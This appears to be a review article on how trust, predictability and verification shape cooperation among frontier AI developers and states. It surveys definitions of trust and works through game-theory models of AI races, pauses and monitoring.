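# Trust and Predictability in Cooperation Among AI Developers and States: Definitions, Measures and Verification

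## What trust means between AI developers and between states

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, strongly influence what these developers may do. A developer or government that fears severe harm from AI might accept limits on its own work if it could expect the others to accept the same limits. Research on trust and predictability among these actors examines what that expectation consists of, how it could be measured, and what produces it.

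Developers could cooperate by each committing a share of their staff and computing power to safety research, slowing down at an agreed point, warning one another when a model does something dangerous, or putting their models through the same tests before release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, notes that companies and nations competing on AI still share interests, for instance in evaluating risks and verifying what others do. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists agreed risk thresholds, shared incident reporting, secure facilities where outsiders can test models, and hardware that would let a company or a state prove it is keeping a commitment without exposing its trade secrets.

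Restraint by one side alone is risky. Suppose one developer holds back a model for six months to finish its safety tests while its rivals carry on. It loses customers and perhaps staff, and a rival's model still brings the danger it was worried about. For a state, the loss could also be military. An agreement does not remove this risk, because each party can gain by breaking it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one reason why a country might break an agreement: the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to whoever develops it, while the catastrophic risks fall on all of humanity. Whether a party holds back therefore depends largely on what it expects the others to do. A favourable expectation of this kind is usually called "trust", a word researchers have used in at least five different senses.

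### Definitions and the measures they imply

Trust has no agreed definition. Devine and van der Meer (2026), in *Trust*, reviewed the twenty most cited political-science articles on the subject from the past ten years and found few shared concepts; some of the articles did not define the word. They did find some agreement that trust is a relationship in which the truster is uncertain and vulnerable because the trustee has some discretion over what happens to the truster. From here on, *trust* means a willingness to depend on another actor's future conduct, based on an expectation about that actor. Most of the definitions below differ from this one in some way, and each implies a different measure.

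*Trust in International Relations*, a volume of case studies, sorts theories of trust between states into three families, which treat trust as rational calculation, as a social phenomenon, or as a matter of psychology. The best-known account of trust as rational calculation is Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2007), a book of game-theoretic models and Cold War history first published in 2005. In Kydd's models, each state is unsure whether the other wants only security or wants to expand. A security seeker prefers to return cooperation, while an expansionist prefers to exploit it. A state's trust in the other is the probability it assigns to the other being a security seeker.

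Kydd builds preferences into the definition because he thinks trust plays no part in cooperation that rests on fear of punishment. Most analyses of cooperation between states start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Players who meet repeatedly can still cooperate because they fear later punishment. In Kydd's view, trust matters only where the other side might prefer mutual cooperation. For an AI developer, the question is how likely its rival would be to match a pause if it had no punishment to fear, and how likely it would be to use the pause to pull ahead. Executives, officials or outside forecasters could be asked to estimate this, but they will tend to give the probability that the rival complies, which depends on both what the rival wants and what it fears.

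The political scientist Aaron Hoffman, in *Building Trust* (2006), treats trust as more than a probability. As Ku and Mitzen (2022) summarise his account in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, the truster confidently expects the trustee to do what is right and counts on it to honour some obligation. Hoffman measures trust by discretion, meaning how many decisions that affect its own interests a government leaves to another, and how loosely it supervises them. The reasoning is that a government that expected abuse would keep those decisions for itself or constrain the other side with detailed rules. Two AI developers that wanted shared safety tests could fix every question and pass mark in advance. Or each could let the other's staff judge which of its models look too dangerous to release, which would be a much stronger sign of trust. Discretion has other causes, though. Where techniques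 change within months, an agreement may leave a lot open simply because its drafters could not foresee what to put in.

Brian Rathbun, who studies the psychology of foreign policy, distinguishes three kinds of trust. *Strategic trust* is the belief that the other side's interests will lead it to cooperate. *Moralistic trust* is the belief that the other side is honest and will keep its word even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. *Generalized trust* is the belief that others are trustworthy in general, which people hold or lack before they know anything about a particular partner. Rathbun focuses on generalized trust and on why two negotiators with the same facts can reach opposite views of an offer. Ku and Mitzen place him among the scholars who treat trust as a trait that is stronger in people with a prosocial temperament.

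Surveys usually measure generalized trust with a single question about whether most people can be trusted or whether one cannot be too careful. Devine and van der Meer complain that such questions leave respondents to define trust themselves. A further problem for AI agreements is that a negotiator's answer is weak evidence of whether she would depend on a particular rival to stop a particular training run, though it may help predict how she reads a first proposal from strangers.

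Organisational research went at the problem through the qualities of the party that receives the trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the willingness of one party to be vulnerable to another, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. They were careful to add that trust is the willingness to take a risk and that actually taking the risk is something else. How willing a party is depends on its own general propensity to trust and on three judgements about the other:

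- *Ability* covers the skills that let a party get things done in a specific domain. A government may sincerely promise a pause and still have no means of detecting a private training run on its own territory.
- *Benevolence* is a wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. The authors' example is a mentor and a protégé.
- *Integrity* means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, since a company could pursue profit at all costs with perfect consistency.

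Each component of trust, such as ability or integrity, can fail separately, and trust in one domain need not carry over to another. For example, a developer might depend on a rival's skill at testing models for biological dangers but not on its care in guarding its models from theft. Trust should therefore be measured with a questionnaire that gives separate ratings, because these show what is missing and a single number does not. Technical help would address a low rating for ability but not a low rating for integrity.

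Between competitors, benevolence seems the weakest of the three. Mayer and colleagues hypothesized, but did not test, that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the parties deal with each other directly. Rivals might never reach that later stage. But rivalry may not rule out trust. In *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts*, Wille, Simon and colleagues (2026) discuss how far trust can grow during a conflict. They argue that conflict forces high-stakes decisions from which each side learns about the other's interests, and that getting through a conflict together can create a bond. Their argument is conceptual and about states, and it is unclear whether it holds for companies racing to release products.

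Modellers use "trust" even more narrowly. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) and *Trust or Check?* (2026) treat it as reduced monitoring where monitoring takes resources.

Considine (2015), in *'Back to the rough ground!'*, argues that it is a mistake to search for the right definition of trust. She draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom the meaning of a word generally lies in its use. Scholars of international relations, she argues, assume that "trust" refers to some stable thing in the world and then disagree about what it is. A broad definition fits almost any episode, while with a narrow one they end up showing that a case meets their own definition, which may be accurate but teaches little about politics. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to have found out what trust really is. It is a weaker objection to a measure with a stated definition, because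 readers can see what a high score would imply. It is also a good reason to be suspicious of comparisons of "levels of trust" across studies that defined the word differently.

### Trustworthiness, reliance and assurance

Trustworthiness is an actor's real disposition and ability to do what others trust it to do, whereas trust is a property of the truster. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a meta-analysis of experiments on people which concluded that the two are "actually different constructs" and need different measures. Despite the name, the three "factors of trustworthiness" described by Mayer and colleagues are perceptions. A questionnaire based on their model therefore measures what one company thinks of another, and the other company may be more or less trustworthy than that opinion suggests. Devine and van der Meer point out that researchers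 have done rather little to link judgements of trust to the trustworthiness of the actors being judged.

Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. If a developer pauses because it trusts a rival that does not deserve it, the rival uses the pause to get ahead. If nobody trusts a developer that does deserve it, the parties never agree to a limit that all of them would have kept. More trust is therefore not always better, and a "trust-building" programme between laboratories could do harm if it built trust in a laboratory that did not deserve it. Kydd makes a similar argument about the Cold War, holding that most of the mistrust was reasonable because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. On Kydd's account, even states that strongly mistrust each other can reassure each other and cooperate if they are in fact trustworthy.

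*Reliance* is broader than trust. To rely on someone is to act on the assumption that they will do a certain thing, for whatever reason. In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but they could hardly have felt betrayed. Similarly, a developer may rely on a rival's habit of releasing models each spring to time its own product launches, even though the rival has no obligation to keep to that schedule.

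*Assurance* is confidence based on the other side's incentives or on penalties, rather than on its character. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. She appears to trust the colleague, but she would behave differently without the manager. Much of what Rathbun calls strategic trust is assurance in this sense.

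A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters for measurement. Let *p* be the probability that a rival would honestly prefer to match a pause, and let *q* be the probability that a rival who would prefer to cheat nevertheless complies, out of fear that inspectors will catch it. If a rival with honest preferences always complies, the overall chance of compliance is

*c* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

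Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.9 for one rival, and the values are reversed for another. In both cases *c* is 0.93, so a forecaster would give the same answer about whether each rival would keep the agreement. If inspections lapsed, or someone found a way to train models without inspectors seeing it, *q* would drop to zero. The chance of compliance would then fall to 0.3 for the first rival but only to 0.9 for the second. Kydd's definition of trust corresponds to *p*, whereas a survey question about whether a rival will comply measures *c*.

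While the inspections last, the parties may not care whether they have trust or predictability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* starts from the idea that verification (agreed procedures for one party to check whether another is keeping a rule) would make useful coordination possible even between countries that distrust each other a good deal.

### Hedging as a sign of trust

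If a forecast of compliance is not enough to show that two states trust each other, an outsider needs other evidence. Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics* (2014), found that other scholars looked for one or more of three signs: that the states cooperate, that they talk of trusting each other, or that they have knowingly accepted vulnerability. Keating and Ruzicka reject all three as inadequate, in theory and in practice.

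Cooperation is the easiest of these to distinguish from trust, because it has many other causes. Mayer and colleagues name outside controls that punish deceit, issues on which the truster has nothing important to lose, and motives that happen to lead the other party to do what the truster wants. Two AI developers might both publish their safety tests because a law obliges them to, or both delay a model because their chips arrived late. An observer couldn't tell from either case whether the developers trusted each other.

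Statements of trust are weak evidence of trust, because they are easy to make and a party that intends to cheat has at least as much reason to make them as an honest one. They may also serve another purpose. Considine studied how the Reagan White House talked about trust in nuclear arms control and found that officials used the word strategically, to tie arms control to human rights. The absence of such statements is no better as evidence of distrust, since old partners seldom feel a need to say that they trust each other.

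Accepted vulnerability is harder to reject as a sign of trust, because most definitions of trust include vulnerability. But a state may accept vulnerability because it finds the possible gain worth the risk, even if it thinks the other side is quite likely to cheat, or because it has no alternative. Keating and Ruzicka disagree with Kydd about how to interpret such risk-taking. In a Kydd-style model, a state that cooperates at odds of six in ten because the prize is large has enough trust by definition. For Keating and Ruzicka, that state has made a calculation, and an observer needs other evidence to tell whether it trusts its partner.

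They look at hedging, the protections a state keeps in case the other side breaks its word. They treat a state's decision not to hedge, or to give up existing hedges, as evidence of a trusting relationship, and they try the idea out on US-Soviet and US-Japanese relations. For AI developers, hedges could include a clause that lets a company leave the agreement at short notice, a reserve of idle chips, or a small team that keeps the paused research ready to resume. The measure would be how many hedges a developer keeps and whether that number falls.

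This is a better indicator than the three it replaces, because a hedge takes resources to maintain and a state that gives one up stands to lose if it has misjudged. But it can also overstate or understate trust.

A state may have no hedges for reasons unrelated to trust. Keating and Ruzicka build on a distinction between trust and confidence that goes back to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, but Luhmann's own version poses a problem for their account. As Mayer and colleagues report it, people have confidence when they do not consider alternatives at all, as when they leave the house every morning without a weapon. They trust when they see that the other may disappoint them and choose to go ahead anyway. An absent hedge is consistent with both, and also with carelessness, where officials should have thought about the danger but did not. To tell these apart, an observer would need a record that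 officials considered a hedge and rejected it. Dropping a hedge is therefore stronger evidence of trust than never having had one, because someone had to decide to drop it.

A state may also have few hedges because it is weak, not because it trusts its partner. A small country with no chips and no leading AI company may be unable to protect itself against a broken promise by a large one. Stiles's *Trust and Hedging in International Relations* provides a partial answer to this worry. It examines how Europe's microstates have dealt with their partners over several centuries, a case where weakness should have prevented hedging if it ever does. Most of them hedged carefully. They agreed only to arrangements with opt-out clauses, a heavy role for themselves in joint decisions, and sunset provisions, under which an arrangement expires unless the parties renew it. Stiles also concludes that cooperation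 does not require trust, which fits with the argument about assurance above. The microstates show that weak states can hedge, at least on paper, but counting clauses does not reveal whether a microstate could have used its opt-out against a determined neighbour. There is no comparable answer to the worry that a party has few hedges because it is careless.

The opposite error, in which a count of hedges suggests distrust where there may be none, is probably more troublesome for AI. Developers have commercial reasons to do most of the things that would also protect them against a cheating rival. A company that keeps improving its models during a partial pause may be hedging against its partner in the agreement, guarding against a third company that never signed, or trying to make money. A better test would look for protections with no other use, such as an exit clause that names the partner,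 but there may not be many of those.

### Why predictability is not trust

Mayer and colleagues argue that an actor can be predictable without being trusted, even if trust rests on expectations, as does Hoffman. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict how this boss will react to bad news, so nobody will risk delivering it.

In an invented example, developer A keeps nine promises in ten and developer B breaks nine in ten. A forecaster who has studied both gives each promise by A a 0.9 chance of being kept and each promise by B a 0.1 chance. One common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for kept, 0 for broken). A perfect score is zero. For ten promises by A, the score is (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09. For ten promises by B, it is (1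 × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10, which is also 0.09. A and B are equally predictable by this measure, but only A is worth relying on. A third developer, C, keeps half its promises, and a forecast of 0.5 for each gives a score of 0.25, so C is less predictable than either A or B.

| Developer | Promises kept out of ten | Forecast for each promise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
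| C | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

C is the least predictable of the three, but keeps five times as many promises as B. A forecaster who knows that an actor keeps a share *p* of its promises, but has no information that distinguishes one promise from another, will get an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). This is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*, so the score doesn't distinguish an actor that reliably keeps its promises from one that reliably breaks them. A prospective partner needs both a high forecast and some reason to believe it is accurate, and the Brier score measures only accuracy.

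Being able to predict B is still useful. A rival that knows B's record will not pause just because B gives its word, and it knows that it needs a hedge, inspectors or a different partner. Even A's record can mislead, because a count of promises gives each the same weight. The nine promises A kept might have been easy ones about publishing reports, and the one it broke a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

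Mayer and colleagues suggest that predictability bears on cooperation more than on trust. People will cooperate with a party they expect to behave well, but it may behave well because of strong controls, and without those controls they might not be willing to depend on it. A record of kept promises is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier forecast of 0.93, since either good character or good inspection could explain it.

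### Who does the trusting

Most of this vocabulary originally described trust between people. Mayer and colleagues built their model for one individual who trusts another, and they warned that researchers who don't specify who trusts whom tend to shift between levels of analysis without noticing. Companies and states such as China are not individuals, and perhaps only their executives and officials can trust.

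*Does Trust Matter?* (Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone, 1998) examined whether trust between two firms is more than trust between the people who deal with each other, using data on 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in electrical equipment manufacturing. It found that the two kinds of trust were "related but distinct", with different effects on how the firms negotiated and how well the exchange went. Zaheer and Harris (2006) give the resulting definition of trust between organisations as the extent to which the members of one hold a collective trust orientation towards the other. So there is some evidence that a company can trust, in a sense that researchers can measure. However, this evidence comes from firms that trade with each other and can usually go to court over a broken contract. Competing AI developers have less reason to wish each other well. States differ even more from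 these firms, and Ruzicka and Keating (2015), in *Going global*, caution that the international environment differs in structure from the domestic and personal relations that most research on trust has studied.

Ku and Mitzen divide international relations scholars who study trust into two camps. Kydd and others treat the state as if it were a person with its own beliefs. Others study leaders and negotiators, which is more psychologically realistic but implies that, if individuals hold the trust, changing the negotiator can change the outcome. Rathbun has asked whether a country can be said to trust another country, or only its leader to trust another leader, and how such trust could ever spread to a government or a society. The same question arises when the heads of two AI laboratories get along well, since either could be replaced within a year.

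Ku and Mitzen argue that personal trust works between states only against a background of *system trust*, a largely unreflective confidence that the existing order of states will continue. They compare it to paper money, which holds its value because people routinely treat it as money without thinking about it. When two leaders sign an agreement, everyone present assumes that the signatures commit two countries. Without that assumption, the leaders would have only their personal regard for each other. Ku and Mitzen also suggest that personal trust between leaders may be destabilising where confidence in the state behind them is weak. Their evidence is a reinterpretation of one summit, the 1985 Geneva meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. But the idea also applies fairly well to companies. A rival can rely on a chief executive's promise to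 pause only if it takes for granted that the board, the investors and the next chief executive will treat the promise as the company's.

Another, simpler difficulty is how to combine the beliefs of different officials. Suppose that three officials must decide on a pause, and that cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that the other side reciprocates is above a break-even probability, or *trust threshold*, of one half. The officials put the chance at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Their average, about 0.57, is above the threshold, as are two of the three estimates. The state pauses if they decide by majority but not if each holds a veto, even though their beliefs are the same in both cases. Whether the state "trusts" its rival therefore depends as much on its decision rules as on its officials' beliefs.

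Hoffman's discretion and Keating and Ruzicka's hedges partly avoid this problem because they are acts of the organisation. Whether a company keeps its reserve team running is a fact about the company, and the decision can remain in force after the people who made it have left. Only individuals hold probabilities and judgements of integrity, so anyone surveying them has to choose whom to ask. At an AI company, the safety staff, the chief executive and the board might well give three different answers.

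## Game-theory models of how much trust cooperation needs

An official who sees a 60% chance that a rival will match a pause might reasonably support or oppose the pause. Her choice depends on how much her country would lose if the rival carried on, how much it would gain if both stopped, and how tempting it would be to cheat. Game theorists combine these stakes into the trust threshold, or break-even probability.

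### Deriving the threshold

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked when AI companies would keep investing in safety if competition tempted them to cut corners. Their simplest model has two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. The table shows one company's payoff in each case, with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

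| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | *a* = 4 | *b* = 0 |
| **Company defects** | *c* = 3 | *d* = 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the rival will cooperate. This covers cooperation for any reason, including fear of inspectors, so it is broader than trust in Kydd's sense. On average, cooperating is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* and defecting is worth *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Askell and colleagues assume that the company cooperates if the first is larger:

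*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Collecting terms gives *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). Here *a* − *c* is what the company gains by returning a rival's cooperation instead of exploiting it, and *d* − *b* is what it loses by cooperating alone. If both are positive, cooperation pays whenever

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. With the numbers in the table, it is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds, so the official with an estimate of 0.6 should vote against the pause. If the payoff for cooperating alone, *b*, were 1 instead of 0, the threshold would be one half and she should vote for it.

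Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is a higher *p*, which they call *high trust*. The other four change the payoffs, and so change how much trust a company needs:

- *Shared upside* means a higher *a*. Customers who pay more for safe products raise it.
- *Low exposure* means a higher *b*. A company whose customers will wait for a delayed product has little to fear from being the only one to delay.
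- *Low advantage* means a lower *c*. A fine for skimping on safety lowers *c*, while a close race raises it, because a small lead then matters more.
- *Shared downside* means a lower *d*. Legal liability for accidents has this effect, and lowers *c* as well.

The inequality above and the names of the factors both imply that cooperation becomes more attractive as *c* falls and *b* rises. One of the paper's footnotes mistakenly states the opposite.

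Raising *a* or *b* by one point, or lowering *c* or *d* by one point, reduces the threshold in the example from two thirds to one half. The effect of a second point depends on the payoff. Raising *a* to 6 or cutting *c* to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.4, while raising *b* to 2 or cutting *d* to 0 lowers it to zero, because the company then loses nothing by cooperating when its partner does not. Larger rewards for mutual restraint can therefore reduce the need for trust but never remove it, whereas enough protection against the loss from cooperating alone can remove it. This makes hedges harder to interpret as a sign of distrust. A developer that keeps its paused research ready to resume may well distrust its partner, but the hedge also raises *b*, which lets the developer cooperate at a level of trust that would otherwise be too low.

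Payoffs and trust also affect each other. A company that learns that its rival now faces heavy fines for cutting corners should raise its estimate of *p*, and its own visible cooperation may then raise the rival's estimate. Askell and colleagues point out that each side's doubts can also feed the other's. They also admit that the two-way choice is crude. Real companies invest in safety to different degrees, can neglect it without deciding to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept to a loosely worded agreement.

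### When more trust does not help

The threshold exists only if the company would rather return cooperation than exploit it. If *c* were 5 instead of 3, the company would get 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating when its rival cooperates. When its rival defects, it would get 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, defecting is the better choice at every value of *p*, even though both companies would do better if both cooperated (4 each) than if both defected (2 each). The original game, with *c* at 3, is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other.

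Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so that the game lasts ten rounds on average. The company now chooses between defecting throughout and cooperating until the rival defects, then defecting for good. If both sides follow the second plan, each expects 40 points. A company that follows it against a constant defector gets nothing in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 18. A constant defector expects 23 against a conditional cooperator (5 in the first round and 18 afterward) and 20 against another constant defector. Putting these totals into the formula gives a threshold of 2/19, or about 0.11. With a 50% chance of another round, the game lasts two rounds on average and the threshold rises to two thirds. If the chance is below one third, defecting is the better choice at any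 level of trust. Kydd would object that these players keep their word because they fear later punishment, which in the terms used here is assurance. But each still has to judge how likely the other is to be following the conditional plan.

In the game of chicken, also called the snowdrift game, more trust makes cooperation less likely. Let *a* be 4 and *c* be 5, as before, but let mutual defection be a disaster worth 0 and cooperating alone be worth 1. The inequality then holds only if *p* is below one half. This game could describe two developers who believe that a race between them would be ruinous but that either could safely go ahead alone. Each then has a reason to do the opposite of what it expects the other to do. Askell and colleagues treat such games as an exception to their claims about trust.

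Unsafe development may not be a dilemma at all. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 points each in a round, while two who both develop safely get 1, so a single round gives them no reason to cooperate on safety. The dilemma comes from risk that builds up over the race. Players who are always safe expect 59 points in total, while those who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise adds cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to a model of a race between countries, and concludes that they could create conditions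 for cooperation. A developer who thinks the danger is small sees no dilemma, so trusting its rivals more would not give it a reason to develop safely.

### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks). Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race self-defeating. A state that expected to end up defenceless might attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge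 of such a system could use it to end democracy at home. If so, each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. In their printed table, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and a state that races alone gets 0. With those numbers, restraint would be best whatever the rival did, and trust wouldn't matter. The 2 and the 0 are presumably swapped, since Katzke and Futerman write that a state does better to race against a racing rival. With the two numbers switched back, the trust threshold is 1 / (8 + 1), or one ninth. They reason that the required probability falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, and that inspections could therefore be enough even if they were far from perfect.

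But the threshold depends on *a* − *c* and *d* − *b*, so it can change even when the gap between *a* and *d* does not. If *a* and *d* stay at 10 and 1 but a state that races alone gets 9, the threshold rises from 1/9 to 1/2. If instead a state that holds back alone gets −8, it rises to 9/17. The second change seems to follow from their own assumptions, because they treat being at the mercy of an armed rival as one of the worst outcomes for a state.

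An example in their paper shows how much trust may be necessary. The United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping the system under control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, and it would consider any outcome of that as catastrophic as losing control of its own system. Racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and holding back a 20% risk, so it races. In the two-by-two game, suppose that catastrophe has a value of 0, every other outcome has a value of 1, and the United States finishes first if it races. Then *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and both *c* and *d* are 0.9. This is still a trust dilemma, since the United States would hold back if it were sure that China would too. But the trust threshold for holding back is 0.9, and its trust in China is 0.8.

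In this example the threshold always equals the state's estimate of its chance of winning safely. At 70%, a trust of 0.8 would be enough for restraint. At 99%, trust would have to be above 0.99. If the state values dominance for its own sake, the trust dilemma can disappear. For example, if a controlled victory is worth 1.2 and mutual restraint is worth 1, racing is worth 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, whatever China does. That is more than mutual restraint is worth, so no amount of trust would make the United States hold back. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states want only security, but in Kydd's models states are unsure whether that is true of each other.

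So their claim holds for a state that takes the dangers of a race seriously, wants security more than supremacy, and believes the same of its rival. They suggest that two states could build considerable trust just by showing that they are rational. But in the example above, a rational state with 99% confidence in its engineers would race against a partner it trusted 98%. Each state needs to know how dangerous the other thinks superintelligence is and what the other would do if it won.

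In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to identify when each kind of game applies. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the result, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, which runs from 0 to 1. Loss of control harms both states equally, and the harm can be far greater than 1. The states may also differ in capability, though greater capability does not guarantee success.

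Four situations can arise. If losing control would do little enough harm, both states race. If it would do great harm, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these levels of harm, they face a trust dilemma. In the fourth situation, called *subversion*, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it. The model's formulas give the following boundaries for two equally capable states, with the harm from losing control measured against the value of a safe victory.

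| Setting | Both race if the cost is | Trust dilemma if the cost is | Both pause regardless if the cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage reduced to 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

Even within the range where there is a trust dilemma, how much trust a state needs varies a lot with the cost of losing control. In the first setting, the trust threshold is about 0.79 if that cost is 2 and about 0.31 if it is 4. Persuading governments that losing control would be worse than they think could therefore do as much for cooperation as building trust between them.

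In the subversion case, more trust would not change what either state does. Suppose the stronger state has a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the other values are as in the first row. The stronger state then pauses whatever the weaker state does, because it doesn't need to hurry. The weaker state races unless the cost of losing control is above about 3.9. The stronger state would pause even if it could predict this perfectly, and the weaker state is already sure that its rival will pause.

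These boundaries depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the cost of losing control, although they accept that what matters is what governments believe about it. They also treat the contest as a single decision. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, relaxes some of these assumptions. According to Roussel and colleagues, its model bridges the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, and includes the returns that states earn during the race and their beliefs about costs and timing.

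### Restraint over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a standstill to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. While the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or *pace*, which means advancing no faster than safety research.

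Whether racing, pacing or both can last depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number for how dangerous a race is. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two firms that start level cannot maintain a slow pace permanently, because either does better by racing away. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while. Between these values, both racing and pacing are self-sustaining, as in a trust dilemma, and expectations decide the outcome. This middle range has width (1 − *g*)*β*, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits. Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries.

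In one example, a firm with a small lead considers slowing to the pace of safety while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. If the rival joins it in pacing, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. A leader choosing between these two plans therefore does better on average by slowing if the chance that the rival will join is above about 17%. The threshold is low because the leader can see what its rival does and start racing again, so it loses far less by pacing alone than it would if the decision were single and irreversible.

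The result changes if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which each firm sees a rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.61 units of the model's time at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Firms that consider the danger moderate would need to discover cheating about seven times faster than firms that consider it severe. Above the upper boundary, pacing is sustainable with any delay, because secret racing is too dangerous to be worth it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models.

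However, the model assumes that each firm knows how much the other values profit and fears disaster. In the version with delayed deployment, the prospect of a race deters cheating in the intermediate range. The model shows how good monitoring must be for assurance to work under these conditions. A developer that suspected its rival of caring too little about disaster would need either faster detection or a reason to believe the rival cares more.

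### Trust as reduced monitoring

All of these models treat trust as a belief, and an outsider cannot see a belief. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* offers a measure based on behaviour. It drops the usual assumption that players in a repeated game learn for free what their partner did. A player has to pay to check, and trusts a partner to the extent that it stops checking after good conduct. Its trusting strategy works as follows:

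1. In the first round, cooperate. After that, pay to check every move and copy it, so that cooperation meets cooperation and defection meets defection. This is the well-known strategy *tit-for-tat*.
2. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set threshold, cooperate without checking in most rounds.
3. In each of these later rounds, check with a fixed probability. If a check reveals a defection, return to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

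The researchers mostly used games averaging 50 rounds, with a threshold of 3 and a checking probability of 0.25. In their main comparisons, each check subtracted 0.25 points from the checking player's score, and mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point a round. Over exactly 50 rounds, tit-for-tat loses 12.5 points to checks. Against a partner that always cooperates, the trusting strategy loses 0.75 points in the first three rounds and about 2.9 in the other 47, about 3.7 in total.

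A trusting player saves by checking less often, but it also takes longer to detect defection. One of the strategies in the model cooperates until it has won its partner's trust and then defects in every round. With a 25% chance of a check each round, the trusting player takes about four rounds on average to catch it, whereas tit-for-tat notices after one. Mutual defection is worth 0 and a lone cooperator never gets less than −1, so the trusting player loses at most 3 points in the three extra rounds. It saves almost 9 points with an honest partner, so it can still come out ahead if a fair number of its partners are dishonest. An AI developer might lose the whole contest after three more undetected defections, and a much higher checking probability would then make sense.

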